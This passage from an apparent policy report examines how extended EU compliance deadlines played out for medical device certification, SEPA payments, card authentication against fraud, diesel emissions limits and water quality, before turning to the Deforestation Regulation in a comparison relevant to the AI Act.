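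That is close to the pace before the rush, even though manufacturers have until 2027 or 2028 to finish. By February 2026, the total included 9,724 applications to change existing certificates, and these applications increase as more manufacturers hold certificates. Applications for first certificates have therefore probably fallen, even though the total has stayed steady.

### How much readier manufacturers are

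Certificates under the device regulation rose from 2,951 in March 2023, the month of the extension, to between 7,000 and 8,900 at the old deadline in May 2024, and to 18,010 in February 2026. On the simplest version of the readiness test, which counts certificates, manufacturers are about twice as ready as they were in May 2024.

The total number of certificates overstates notified bodies' progress because it includes renewals and amendments. In February 2026, about 9,700 were first-time certificates, a little over half the total. Manufacturers had held 25,034 valid certificates under the old directives in spring 2022. The European Commission described the number of new certificates by October 2024 as comparable to the number under the directives, but its own figures for devices are 10,554 new certificates and 25,034 old ones. The figures for diagnostics are closer, at 1,273 and 1,551, although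 far more tests need a certificate now than before. These comparisons are approximate because one new certificate can cover more or fewer products than an old one, and manufacturers have stopped selling some products.

How many certificates notified bodies would have issued under the original deadline is also unclear. In November 2022 they expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024 if nothing changed. They reached that number in about March 2024, a year after the extension, so the longer deadline did not stop certification. Between February and October 2025 they issued certificates faster than ever.

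Some of that was probably a delayed effect of the 2024 rush. Most notified bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing a contract to certify a manufacturer's quality management system, and many take longer if the product needs its own certificate. Manufacturers that signed in the spring or summer of 2024 would therefore have received certificates from about the middle of 2025. A slowdown after that would be expected even if nobody had decided to wait. The rise of only 503 in the four months to February 2026 is too small for this to be the only cause, but one body changed how it counts, which lowered that figure by an unknown amount.

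The shortage of notified bodies, one of the two reasons for the 2023 extension, has largely ended. There were 36 for medical devices at the time of the proposal and 52 in early 2026. When notified bodies gave reasons for refusing device applications, they named their own lack of resources in only 30 of 524 cases. This probably understates the problem, because a body short of staff may well discourage a manufacturer before it applies. But the Commission also found that capacity for devices had recovered to about its level under the old directives, though it was still unsure about diagnostics. In this respect the extension worked as its defenders said it would, by giving governments time to approve more notified bodies and giving those bodies time to hire.

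### Whether the dates of 2027 and 2028 will hold

The EU had already postponed the start of the device regulation once before it extended the transition, and it has extended the transition for diagnostics twice. Its record of keeping to new dates is poor so far. But the pandemic caused the first device postponement, so it would be unfair to treat the second as simply a consequence of the first.

The current deadlines have not arrived yet, but a rough calculation suggests they could be tight. By February 2026 manufacturers had lodged about 21,000 device applications, excluding refused applications and those for changes to existing certificates, and had received about 9,700 first-time certificates. Since June 2024 the number of first-time certificates has grown by about 200 a month, or about 300 a month if the calculation stops before late 2025, when some certification bodies changed how they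 count. At those rates, certifying the remaining 11,300 or so applications would take until 2029 or 2030.

The calculation is crude. Manufacturers have withdrawn some applications and moved others from one notified body to another, which counts them twice. One application can also lead to several certificates, which skews the result the other way. Notified bodies could also work faster if they received complete files. Citeline's *TEAM-NB Survey Shows Slow But Promising Progress Towards MDR/IVDR Certification* reports that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, thought full compliance by the extended deadlines was achievable but said manufacturers were causing their own delays with incomplete documentation.

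### Certifiers with too little work

Team-NB (2026) reported a quite different problem in May 2026: its members were losing assessors. Their own assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025, the first fall in more than ten years, and their outside contractors by 21%. Manufacturers had suspended applications and postponed assessments already under way. Members had laid people off, and some might have to close. Because training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, they could not quickly rebuild if the work came back.

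The cuts followed a rapid expansion. In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025*, members' assessment staff grew from the equivalent of 2,278 full-time employees in 2021 to 3,631 in 2024, then fell to 3,358 in 2025. Part of the growth came from new members joining, but the 2025 fall happened even though the association gained members that year too.

The share of medical device files that reached notified bodies with less than a quarter of the required documents fell from 57% in 2021 to 23% in 2025, but about 65% of files in 2025 were still missing at least half of the required documents. For diagnostics, the share with less than a quarter of the documents rose from 11% to 42% in a year, perhaps because the application deadline brought in manufacturers who had never dealt with a notified body.

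Submissions for devices that use AI or machine learning fell by half, to 86 under the device regulation, while certificates for these devices rose by 40%. The association attributed the rise in certificates to a large number of submissions the year before.

One of Team-NB's stated aims is to protect the "legal and commercial interests" of notified bodies, which earn fees from assessments, so its warning about closures is also an argument for giving them more work. The staffing figures are probably sound, because 41 organisations reported them and are unlikely to have invented lay-offs. The explanation for the lay-offs deserves more caution, as does the association's claim that its members had "more than enough resources to meet market needs". It made that claim in a year of low demand, when most certificates still took more than a year to obtain.

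The size of the fall in applications is uncertain as well. According to the cumulative totals in the press release, Team-NB's members received 5,043 new device applications in 2025, down 21% from 6,396 in 2024. One chart in the survey has a higher total for 2024, which would make the fall 43%. Some fall was inevitable in either case, because 2024 included the rush before the cut-off.

### Waiting for the deadline or for easier rules

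Manufacturers had reason to slow down in 2025, both because the deadline was now two or three years away and because the rules might soon get easier. The Commission started evaluating both regulations in 2024, announced in August 2025 that it would revise them, and published its proposal on 16 December 2025. Team-NB blamed the expected revision for the slump, which it thought would last until the revision was voted on.

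Applications fell straight after May 2024, more than a year before the Commission announced a revision. The longer deadline alone would explain that fall, since manufacturers that had met the condition had no further reason to hurry. Applications did not immediately drop again from August 2025, as they should have if the revision were the main cause. The institute's figures for July to October 2025 are the highest since the rush. Applications seem to have almost stopped between October 2025 and February 2026, when manufacturers could read the proposal itself, but changes in counting affect the figures for those months.

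Suspended applications are better evidence that the revision is causing delay. A manufacturer that has applied and signed a contract has already met the main conditions for the extra time. If it then asks its notified body to stop, it may be spreading out the cost, or it may be hoping to avoid paying for an assessment that the new rules would make cheaper or unnecessary. In the second case, it is sensible to wait until the requirements are clear, and the Commission itself created the uncertainty.

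The two causes also work together. When the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024, a manufacturer couldn't risk waiting for a revision. Now that the deadline has been extended to December 2027 or 2028, it can wait, and the revision gives it a reason to. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a separate share of the slump to each cause.

New devices could help show whether the longer deadline reduced submissions. They do not benefit from the extended transition, because nobody may sell them without a certificate under the new rules. If submissions for new devices fell as much as those for legacy devices, the longer deadline could not be the reason. AI submissions halved, but this is weak evidence because the group is small and mixed. It probably includes older software that needs a notified body for the first time and does benefit from the transition. Makers of AI devices also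 faced uncertainty about the AI Act, and the December 2025 proposal would also change how the Act treats medical devices. In addition, AI submissions had been unusually high the year before.

### What manufacturers report

The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveyed manufacturers three times, and its *Study overview and survey results of the 3rd EO survey* (2026) compares the answers. The first survey, with data to October 2023, had 658 usable responses. The second, a year later, had 254, and the third, with data to October 2025, had 213. Some respondents were importers or represented foreign manufacturers, but the rows below cover only manufacturers of medical devices other than diagnostics.

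| Device manufacturers | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number that answered | 501 | 161 | 152 |
| Have a contract with a notified body | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Need a contract but have none | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| At most 10% of their products certified | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| More than 90% of their products certified | 22% | 22% | 35% |

The timing matches what the notified bodies reported. Many manufacturers signed contracts in the year of the cut-off, leaving almost none without one. Certification barely increased that year, then picked up the next. Most manufacturers had either nearly all of their products certified or nearly none. In October 2025, seventeen months after the original deadline, 38% of manufacturers still had at most a tenth of their products certified.

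These samples are not representative. The institute distributed the questionnaire partly through industry associations and LinkedIn, so it doesn't know how many companies saw it and cannot calculate a response rate. More than half of the third survey's respondents had answered an earlier one. Manufacturers that gave up on the EU market are unlikely to have replied, which would make the results overstate the industry's readiness. Companies with a grievance about the rules may have been more likely to reply, which would bias the answers on costs and delays. The third survey's respondents may account for only about 4% of device applications. The improvement from 50% to 38% could therefore reflect real progress, a change in who answered, or both.

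Manufacturers and notified bodies also disagree about who is slow. In the third survey, 80% of device manufacturers said they met the deadlines they had agreed with their notified body. More than half of manufacturers said it took at least 19 months to get a certificate for both the quality management system and the product, while most notified bodies said it took 13 to 18 months. The European Commission found that the two sides account for almost equal shares of the time.

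Almost half of the device manufacturers, 73 of 152, had stopped supplying some product to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said the product's revenue did not justify the cost of a new certificate, and 37 mentioned low sales. More time doesn't solve that problem, because if a hospital buys forty units of an instrument a year, certifying it in 2028 is not much more profitable than certifying it in 2024. An extension can keep such a product on the market for a few more years, but the manufacturer may still drop it afterwards.

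### From more time to different rules

The European Commission presented the 2023 extension as changing only the timing, "without altering the substance of those requirements". This was nearly true, but the law also removed the last date for selling legacy devices already in the supply chain, which amounts to grandfathering that stock. The Commission wanted to avoid throwing away safe products.

Less than three years later, the Commission proposed changing the requirements themselves. Its evaluation had concluded that the extensions relieved the immediate risk of shortages but had "limited effects on resolving the underlying hurdles". It found the costs high and often disproportionate, especially for small companies and makers of products for rare conditions. The proposal would require notified bodies to give micro and small manufacturers large fee discounts and would loosen some requirements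 for monitoring devices after sale. Al-Faruque's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (2026) reports that Team-NB wants some of the monitoring restored because patients might be less safe without it. Team-NB's *Position paper on MDR IVDR revision impact on the sector* (2026) warns about weaker controls generally and calls the Commission's estimate of savings unrealistic given what notified bodies earn. The association may be right about safety, but fewer checks would also mean less income for its members.

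The rules may well be cut back after the extensions, although as of May 2026 the vote had not yet taken place. Even if they are, that wouldn't show that the extensions caused the cuts. The regulation already required an evaluation by May 2027, the EU has been simplifying rules of all kinds, and complaints about the cost of certification would have reached Brussels whatever the deadline. If the May 2024 deadline had held, the resulting shortages might even have led to a faster and less careful rewrite.

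The extensions probably affected who would gain from a lighter certification procedure. If every manufacturer had paid for its new certificates by 2024, a lighter procedure would have helped mainly with new products and renewals. Many companies have not yet paid, so they would save on the first round too. Companies that complied early have already borne costs that their slower competitors may partly avoid, which might make them less willing to comply early with the next EU deadline.

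### Shortages avoided and harm done

The case for the 2023 extension rested on a predicted shortage that never happened, so we can only guess how large it would have been. By the end of February 2024 notified bodies had issued about 4,500 first-time certificates, and some 17,000 old ones were due to expire between January and May of that year. Even if a firm deadline had made manufacturers move much faster, they could hardly have replaced all the old certificates in time. Many products would have lost their certificates, including some that hospitals could not easily replace. National authorities had agreed in December 2022 on a common way to let manufacturers bridge a gap between certificates, but the Commission didn't think this approach could handle so many cases at once.

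Hospitals still had trouble getting devices after the extension. In the European Commission's evaluation, almost 60% of healthcare professionals had faced shortages in the previous three years. The evaluation couldn't separate the effects of the regulations from those of broken supply chains or changes in demand, partly because no one knows how many devices were on the market before. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities if a supply interruption could seriously endanger patients. They had sent about 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation, roughly a third of them about devices without an alternative. That is not many for a market of this size, but manufacturers decide for themselves what counts as serious.

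On the other side, no one has counted the patients who were harmed by legacy devices and would have been protected by the new rules. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, but the regulations also require manufacturers to report more, and the Commission could not say how much of the rise came from that. It also could not compare devices certified under the new rules with legacy devices, which still dominated the market. Corrective actions by manufacturers, such as recalls, rose by only about 1%, which is mildly reassuring because they would probably have risen more if devices had become much more dangerous.

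The Commission also points out that there has been no major safety crisis since the regulations came in. This is weak evidence, because PIP sold its implants for years before anyone found out, and the tools meant to catch the next such case are also late. The system that gives each device a traceable number does not cover legacy devices, and the part of the EU database that will collect incident reports was still not in use at the end of 2025.

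Only one of the 73 manufacturers that had withdrawn products named recalls or safety concerns as a reason. One might expect more if the new assessments were exposing many dangerous legacy devices, but companies have little reason to volunteer that in a survey. Some of the devices that will fail or never finish the assessment presumably have poor clinical evidence, and the extension keeps those on sale for up to four and a half years longer. The assessment was meant to establish how bad these devices are, so the number of patients they will harm in that time is not yet known.

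## Payment fraud, diesel emissions and water quality under extended deadlines

A count of certificates is weak evidence of how patients fared. But some other EU rules with extended deadlines cover things that people measure regularly: the format of bank payments, card fraud, exhaust gas and the state of rivers. We can therefore compare measurements from before and after the extra time to look for results as well as preparations. This works well for the two payment rules but much less well for diesel cars and water.

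### Bank payments in a common format

In 2012 the EU gave banks and companies in the euro area until 1 February 2014 to adopt the common payment formats of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA). The formats covered credit transfers, in which the payer sends money, and direct debits, in which a company such as an electricity supplier collects it. Nobody's safety depended on the change, so this case cannot show whether delays injure people. But the European Central Bank (ECB) published the share of payments in the new formats every month, which makes the effect of the deadline unusually easy to follow.

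By November 2013 the new formats accounted for only 64% of credit transfers and 26% of direct debits. On 9 January 2014, about three weeks before the 1 February deadline, the Commission proposed letting banks process the old formats until 1 August. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 248/2014* (2014) explains that without the delay, banks would have had to refuse payments in the old formats even though their systems could still handle them, and small companies and consumers might have had to wait for their money. Because enforcing the rule would have caused this harm, the case differs from delaying a safety rule, which risks the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

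This was in effect a postponement for everybody, although the European Commission (2014) presented its proposal as leaving the formal deadline unchanged.

| Month | Credit transfers in the new format | Direct debits in the new format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2013 | 64% | 26% |
| December 2013 | 74% | 41% |
| January 2014 | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| February 2014 (original deadline) | 93.9% | 80.3% |
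| March 2014 | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| April 2014 | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| May 2014 | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| June 2014 | 97.6% | 95% |

All these figures are the ECB's. Those for the first two months come from the ECB's *New statistics show SEPA migration gathers pace in December* (2014), those for the next five from SEPA for Corporates' *SEPA Status* (2014), a blog post that copies the ECB's data, and those for the last from Payments Industry Intelligence's *The state of SEPA*.

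Most of the change happened around the original deadline. The share of direct debits rose by 54 percentage points in the three months to February and by only 15 in the next four. Companies kept switching after 9 January even though they knew that the Commission wanted to give them more time. Many had planned to switch close to the deadline and presumably had booked the staff and software. They also couldn't be sure of getting the extra months. The legislators had to backdate the law to 31 January because they adopted it on 26 February and the Official Journal published it on 20 March. The ECB complained in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 22 January 2014* (2014) that the proposal had confused the markets. Two days earlier, it had urged companies to finish by 1 February regardless.

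The late and untidy decision may therefore have kept up much of the pressure to meet the first deadline. A proposal made a year earlier could have had quite a different effect.

Progress slowed after February, as one would expect when everyone has more time, but picked up again for direct debits in June. German banks reported 86% of direct debits in the new format in July, according to The Global Treasurer's *SEPA in Germany* (2014), and the ECB's figure for Germany in August was 100%. The two figures may not count exactly the same payments, but they fit the pattern of companies finishing just before the new deadline.

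National figures vary widely.

| Direct debits in the new format | January 2014 | February 2014 | August 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 15% | 49% | 100% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 100% |
| Italy | 34% | 53% | 100% |
| Ireland | 61% | 90% | 100% |
| Slovakia | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cyprus | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These figures come from the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation EU n°260/2012* (2017). A low figure in January did not always mean that a country was unprepared. Slovakia's was nearly zero a month before the deadline because the country switched almost everything at once, as planned.

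Countries could also use less than the full six months, as The Global Treasurer's *SEPA 2014 and Beyond* describes. Ireland set its own cut-off at the end of March, and in May only 0.4% of its direct debits still used the old format, compared with about 12% across the euro area. This suggests two months might have been enough elsewhere, although Ireland is small and was already ahead in February.

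The effect of keeping the original deadline is uncertain. In February about 6% of credit transfers and 20% of direct debits still used the old formats. The ECB's *Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) reaches major milestone for retail payments* (2014) puts the total at more than 2 billion payments a month, so at those rates banks would have had to refuse at least 120 million payments in February alone. A firm deadline would have reduced that number, but probably not to zero.

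The new deadline was not postponed again. In Germany it passed on 1 August without noticeable disruption, and the Commission later judged that six months had been enough. Governments could still use some exceptions until February 2016, for example for national payment products with a small market share. By May 2017 they had ended all of these except one in Estonia, where some banks still converted old account numbers.

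The law had promised that people could pay any bill in the EU from a single euro account, but reaching 100% did not stop some tax offices, utilities and telecoms companies from refusing foreign accounts. The Dutch central bank received more than 250 complaints, mostly from consumers about companies. In several countries, the authority in charge had powers over banks but not over the companies that sent the bills. The ECB's monthly figures could not include these refusals, because a refused account produces no payment to count. Banks and companies had also taken shortcuts to meet the deadline and still had to fix them, according to The Global Treasurer's *Achieving the Real Benefits of SEPA* (2014).

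### Online card payments and fraud

The second payment rule, strong customer authentication, does protect people from a measurable harm. It requires anyone paying by card online to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, so a thief who has only the card number should be unable to use it. The rule has applied since 14 September 2019.

In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national banking supervisors, told them they could delay enforcing the strong customer authentication requirement for online card payments. In October it set 31 December 2020 as the end of this grace period. The EBA also prescribed what banks and payment companies had to do in the meantime and required them to report their progress.

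In May 2020 the Merchant Risk Council (2020), an association whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, asked the Commission for six more months. It said the pandemic had left companies short of staff and that tests were still finding faults between merchants and banks. British supervisors had just granted the same extension. The Commission refused in June and again in July. The official who replied found it disturbing to hear from everyone involved that "the problem always lies somewhere else". He said that companies had known the rules since November 2017 at the latest, and that the growth of online shopping in the pandemic made protection more urgent.

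The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) covers the last months of the grace period and the first four months after it. The first four rows below show the median across countries, and the last two show the average.

| | June 2020 | September 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online merchants able to use strong authentication | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
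| Cards set up for it | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| Cardholders enrolled | 61% | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Card transactions in breach of the rule | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Fraud as a share of payment value, reported by cardholders' banks | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Fraud as a share of payment value, reported by merchants' payment companies | 0.17% | 0.18% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

Merchants and banks became able to comply during the grace period, mostly in its last three months. But most transactions didn't comply until the period ended. In the last quarter of 2020, when 91% of merchants in the median country could use strong authentication, 60% of transactions still broke the rule. Four months later, only 11% did.

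Merchants had good reason to wait, because an extra step at the checkout makes some customers give up, and a shop that introduces it before its competitors may lose sales to them. EuroCommerce (2021), the retailers' association, complained in April 2021 that confused customers were abandoning purchases. Once every shop has to ask for the second proof, moving first is no longer a disadvantage. With this kind of rule, being ready to comply evidently protects nobody by itself, and most of the protection comes with enforcement.

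Enforcement didn't start everywhere at full strength on 1 January 2021. According to the Banco de España, some national authorities considered phasing it in, for example by requiring authentication for large payments before smaller ones.

The use of strong authentication also grew less than the drop in breaches suggests. The rule exempts some payments, including small ones and those that a bank judges safe after analysing the risk. Between the last quarter of 2020 and April 2021, the average share of payments for which cardholders' banks used an exemption rose from 12% to 35%. In April the banks asked for strong authentication in only 29% of payments. Using exemptions is lawful and spares customers a step when the risk is low, but some companies reported theirs incorrectly.

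Cardholders' banks reported that fraud's share of payment value halved between June 2020 and April 2021. Half of that fall came before enforcement began, when most transactions still broke the rule, so something else may have contributed. The EBA said only that the fall coincided with the spread of strong authentication and may have resulted from it. The figures also leave out fraud that banks discovered later, but this should affect every period similarly, so it should matter more for the level of fraud than for the trend.

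The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* allows a better comparison because it covers cards issued in the SEPA countries, wherever people used them. Fraud without a physical card, which is mostly online, fell by 12% to €1.28 billion in 2021, while the value of all card payments rose by 12%. This fraud fell for purchases processed within SEPA, where the rule or a similar national one generally applied, and rose for purchases processed elsewhere. If the pandemic or better detection by banks had been the main cause, fraud should have fallen in both places.

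The purchases processed elsewhere are an imperfect control group. Total fraud on these purchases fell by about 30% in 2020, when people travelled less, so part of the increase in 2021 may have been a return to normal. Criminals may also have moved to shops outside the area because the rule made shops inside it harder to defraud, in which case the comparison overstates the rule's benefit.

The EBA (2022) also found that the share of fraud was five times higher without strong authentication than with it by number of payments, and three times higher by value. The two groups differ in other ways, so these ratios do not directly measure the rule's effect. The group without strong authentication includes payments that banks had judged safe, which would make the true effect larger, but it may also include payments to riskier shops, which would make it smaller.

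The ECB's figures allow a rough estimate of what the grace period cost. Online fraud was about €175 million lower in 2021 than in 2020, or about €355 million lower than if it had grown in line with all card payments. If strong authentication caused all of this reduction and would have saved as much in each month of the grace period, fifteen months without enforcement cost between €220 million and €440 million. Both assumptions tend to make the estimate too high, although the gradual start of enforcement in 2021 has the opposite effect. The data also include the United Kingdom, which delayed enforcement for longer.

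Enforcing the rule in September 2019 would also have stopped many honest customers from buying things online, because banks would have refused their payments. The Commission's official recalled that the industry was very poorly prepared and that many merchants had not heard of the rule. The Merchant Risk Council gave the example of someone who ordered groceries in advance and couldn't collect them because the payment failed. Nobody has counted the purchases that the grace period saved, so they can't be compared with the fraud. But the loss was at least limited to money, and the deadline stayed at 31 December 2020 despite an industry campaign and a pandemic.

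According to the EBA (2025), strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially in card payments. Total payment fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, partly because more criminals now trick people into making the payment themselves. If the authentication rule had taken effect many years late instead of one, criminals might already have replaced much of the fraud it could prevent with other kinds.

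### Diesel cars

In 2007 the European Parliament agreed to limit nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. For years cars had to meet the limit only in a laboratory. Then it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test and switched off the emission controls afterwards, so the cars went well above the limit on the road.

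In 2016 the Commission added a test on real roads, but it let cars emit more in that test than in the laboratory. The road limit was 168 milligrams for a transitional period and 120 after that, according to the German broadcaster DW. These are 2.1 and 1.5 times the laboratory limit, ratios that officials call conformity factors. Agence Europe reported that the looser limits took effect in September 2017. The transitional one lasted until 2021, according to BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling*.

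The two limits had different purposes. According to a legal commentary from the University of Copenhagen (2022), the Commission justified its correction by the uncertainty of on-road measurements. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so a car that meets the limit exactly might fail because of a measuring error. That can justify a lasting margin, though not necessarily one of 50%, but it cannot justify a temporary margin of 110%, because the equipment did not become that much more accurate when the temporary margin ended in 2021. The additional 48 milligrams gave manufacturers time to adapt. A little over half of the 88 milligrams above the limit was therefore a delay, and the rest was a relaxation with no end date.

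Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the regulation in court in the summer of 2016. They feared it would stop them from keeping cars that met the looser limits off their streets, according to Climate Case Chart's *Ville de Paris and Others v European Commission*. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed with them on the main point. It struck down the looser limits but left the test itself in place. An adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union later summarised the General Court's reasoning, which was that the Commission had set the values so high that it had in effect changed a limit only the legislators could change.

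The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed and won. In January 2022 the Court of Justice set aside the ruling because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, which therefore had no right to bring the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to loosen the limits. By then the transitional limit had already expired. According to the Greens/EFA's *Ruling stops license to pollute* (2018), the group had also tried to block the change in Parliament in 2016 but fell short of the majority it needed.

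A car that runs 15,000 kilometres a year emits 1.2 kilograms of nitrogen oxides at the original limit and 2.5 kilograms at the transitional limit. A million such cars could therefore emit an additional 1,320 tonnes a year during the extra time. The temporary part of the margin would account for 720 tonnes and the lasting part for 600 tonnes.

The cars' actual emissions may have been quite different. Some manufacturers probably built cars that emitted well below 168 milligrams, either because they sold the same model for several years or because they wanted to be sure of passing. Other cars might have passed the test but emitted more in conditions it didn't cover, such as very cold weather. Only measurements of cars approved under the transitional limit can settle this, and they would need a baseline for comparison.

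Whether the Commission's rule increased pollution depends on what it is compared with. It allowed more pollution than enforcing 80 milligrams on the road from 2017 would have, but probably less than having no road test, because earlier cars had gone far over the limit when there was no such test. Neither critics nor defenders of the rule can know how many models manufacturers could have brought down to 80 milligrams by 2017 if the Commission had insisted.

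Estimating the effect on health takes several more steps, each of which adds uncertainty. Researchers have to work out how many cars of each generation are on the road, where people drive them, how the exhaust changes the air people breathe, and how many illnesses and deaths result. They also have to separate out the cars from before 2017, which never had to pass a road test and so did not benefit from the extra time. An estimate of all deaths from diesel emissions above the limit would include those cars and overstate the harm caused by the conformity factors.

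Unlike card fraud, diesel pollution continues after the delay ends. A car bought in 2019 may stay in use for fifteen years or more, and nobody has to refit it when the stricter limit takes effect. A postponement of about three years for new cars therefore affects the air for much longer, mainly in cities and along busy roads, where residents gained little from the extra time.

### Rivers, lakes and groundwater

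The Water Framework Directive of 2000 required EU countries to bring all their waters to good status by 2015. Unlike the other rules in this comparison, it allowed extensions from the start. Governments could extend the deadline for a particular river or lake to 2021 and then to 2027, on grounds such as technical difficulty or disproportionate cost. The directive shows what can happen when everyone knows from the beginning that the first deadline is flexible, although its extensions are not postponements in the strict sense.

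To reach good status, surface waters must meet chemical standards and ecological standards, which concern the plants and animals that live there. Groundwater must meet standards for quantity and chemicals. As the EEB (2023), a federation of environmental groups, explains, a water body that fails any one standard fails overall, although artificial or heavily altered waters have a lower ecological standard to meet.

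Countries missed the 2015 deadline, and the state of their waters has improved little since 2010, according to the European Environment Agency (EEA). In 2021, when the first extension ended, 37% of Europe's surface water bodies had good or high ecological status and 29% had good chemical status. A water body needs both to have good status overall, so at most 29% can have had it. The Ecologic Institute's *Europe's State of Water 2024* (2024) reports that 77% of groundwater, by area, was in good chemical condition.

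Other official figures for the same year differ slightly. The EEA's *Ecological status of surface waters* gives 39.6% for ecological status in the EU. The Commission's assessment, as reported in the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission reports show faster progress is needed across Europe to protect waters*, gives 39.5% for ecological status and 26.8% for chemical status. The differences are too small to matter, since the target was close to 100%.

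Sources disagree more about the trend. The EEA's indicator shows ecological status still declining, while the journalist Léa Sanchez reports that the Commission found modest improvements across Europe. Improved government monitoring may be part of the reason, because testing more rivers for more substances will reveal more failures even if the water is no dirtier.

The strict pass mark can also hide progress. A river that failed four standards in 2010 and fails one today is cleaner but still counts as a failure. A water body with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The share of waters in good status can therefore be low even when most individual standards are met. The law still requires waters to meet every standard, as governments agreed in 2000.

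The 2027 deadline is now a year away, and countries will almost certainly miss it. The EEA said in October 2024 that Europe was not on track, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Health of Europe's waters isn't good* (2024). Sanchez reported that the Commission said in February 2025 that governments would not reach the target. Governments' plans for the years to 2027 are their last under the current deadlines. After that, the directive allows more time only where natural recovery is too slow.

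Monitoring of water quality is also slow. The figures for 2021 came out in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 they are still the latest for the whole EU. If the lag is similar, the public will learn in about 2030 how many waters met the 2027 deadline. By contrast, for bank payments in 2014, the ECB had the December figures by 20 January.

The share of waters in good status is not enough to establish whether twelve extra years led governments to put off the work. The EEA says that countries must urgently carry out all the measures needed for good ecological status, which is consistent with delay because it implies that many have not yet done so. But even a government that acted promptly might have failed, because fertiliser can take decades to pass through the ground into a well, and a ban on a chemical doesn't remove what already lies in the riverbed. To distinguish delay from slow recovery, one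 would have to know for each water body whether the government had finished its planned measures, and how long ago.

### Why the payment rules finished first

| | Bank payments | Card payments | Diesel cars | Water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time | 6 months | 15 months | Over 3 years, plus a lasting margin | Up to 12 years |
| Who had to act | Banks, companies and public bodies | Banks, payment companies and merchants | Car manufacturers | Governments, and through them farms, industry and water utilities |
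| Steps along the way | Monthly progress figures and some earlier national cut-offs | Set actions and progress reports | One intermediate limit | A new plan every six years |
| How soon results were known | Within weeks | Within months | When a new model took the road test | After about three years |
| Who bore the cost of lateness | Mainly banks running two systems | Cardholders, banks and merchants | People breathing the exhaust | People and wildlife that depend on the water |
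| Result | Nearly complete at the new date | Few breaches in most countries four months after enforcement began | Road limit still above 80 milligrams when the transition ended | At most 29% of surface waters in good status in 2021 |

Shorter extensions were followed by better results in these cases, but this does not show that short extensions work and long ones fail. The length of an extension, like the choice of which laws to postpone, depends partly on how hard the task is. The Commission could offer six months for bank payments because the work was nearly done. If it had given governments six months to clean up their rivers, the rivers would have been just as dirty at the end.

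Frequent reporting has the same problem. Supervisors could follow the payment rules closely because every payment leaves an electronic record, whereas someone has to take samples from a river and count the insects in it. The reports may have made companies comply sooner, but there is no similar payment rule without reports to compare them with. The figures at least made it harder for companies to overstate or understate their readiness.

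Payments also depend on a few central organisations. When a bank changes its systems, all its customers can use the new format, and a single payment company may serve millions of merchants, according to the EBA. This is probably why 98% of all EU merchants could use strong authentication in December 2020, while the median country was at 91%. No comparable organisation can clean a river for thousands of farms, and a government that tries must overcome objections from people who may vote against it.

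These cases also differ in who is harmed by delay, which may matter more for other laws. A company that missed the bank payment deadline risked not getting its money, and a bank that was slow on card security would bear some of the fraud. Both had reasons to comply even when nobody was enforcing the rule, although merchants' fear of losing customers evidently outweighed such reasons. A car manufacturer loses nothing when exhaust from its customers' cars harms a stranger, and much the same is true of a farm that pollutes the water of people downstream. In such cases, extra time mostly benefits those who cause the harm, and they have little reason to want the extension to end.

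Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from the others, because the two payment rules also had better data, an easier task and fewer central actors. But the cases do show that the length of a delay is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Fraud fell within months of enforcement, and most of the harm from the grace period stopped when the period ended. Cars sold during a delay, however, stay on the road for years, and groundwater may remain polluted long after the extended deadline.

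## What followed the first postponement of other EU laws

Few safety rules have monthly data like those on bank payments. But every EU law has a record of amendments, so it is fairly easy to find out whether a postponed rule started on its new date, was postponed again or lost part of its content. The outcomes were quite different for laws on deforestation, corporate sustainability, biocides and wireless devices.

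### Choosing and comparing the cases

A law is useful for comparison with the AI Act if companies knew its compliance deadline before the EU postponed it, and legislators have since had time to act again. Many laws probably meet these conditions, and the ones in this section were chosen for these reasons. The EU postponed the rules for wireless devices for the same official reason as the AI Act. It changed the deforestation and sustainability laws during the same campaign to simplify EU rules. The rules on biocides have the longest history, at more than 25 years.

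A list chosen this way will probably contain too many repeated delays, because it draws on what journalists, law firms and campaigners publish, and they write much more about a law that is postponed twice than about one that is postponed once and then applies.

For each case, the comparison covers whether the rule applied on its first new date, whether the EU postponed it again, and whether the EU cut the rule's content by removing companies, products or duties. A law can be in more than one group. Guidance that only explains a duty doesn't count as a cut, although a lenient explanation can come close to one.

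### Deforestation: two delays and a lighter law

The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many goods made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if the goods don't come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Companies have to find out where the goods were produced, assess the risk and file a due diligence statement in a Commission database. Larger companies were due to start complying on 30 December 2024.

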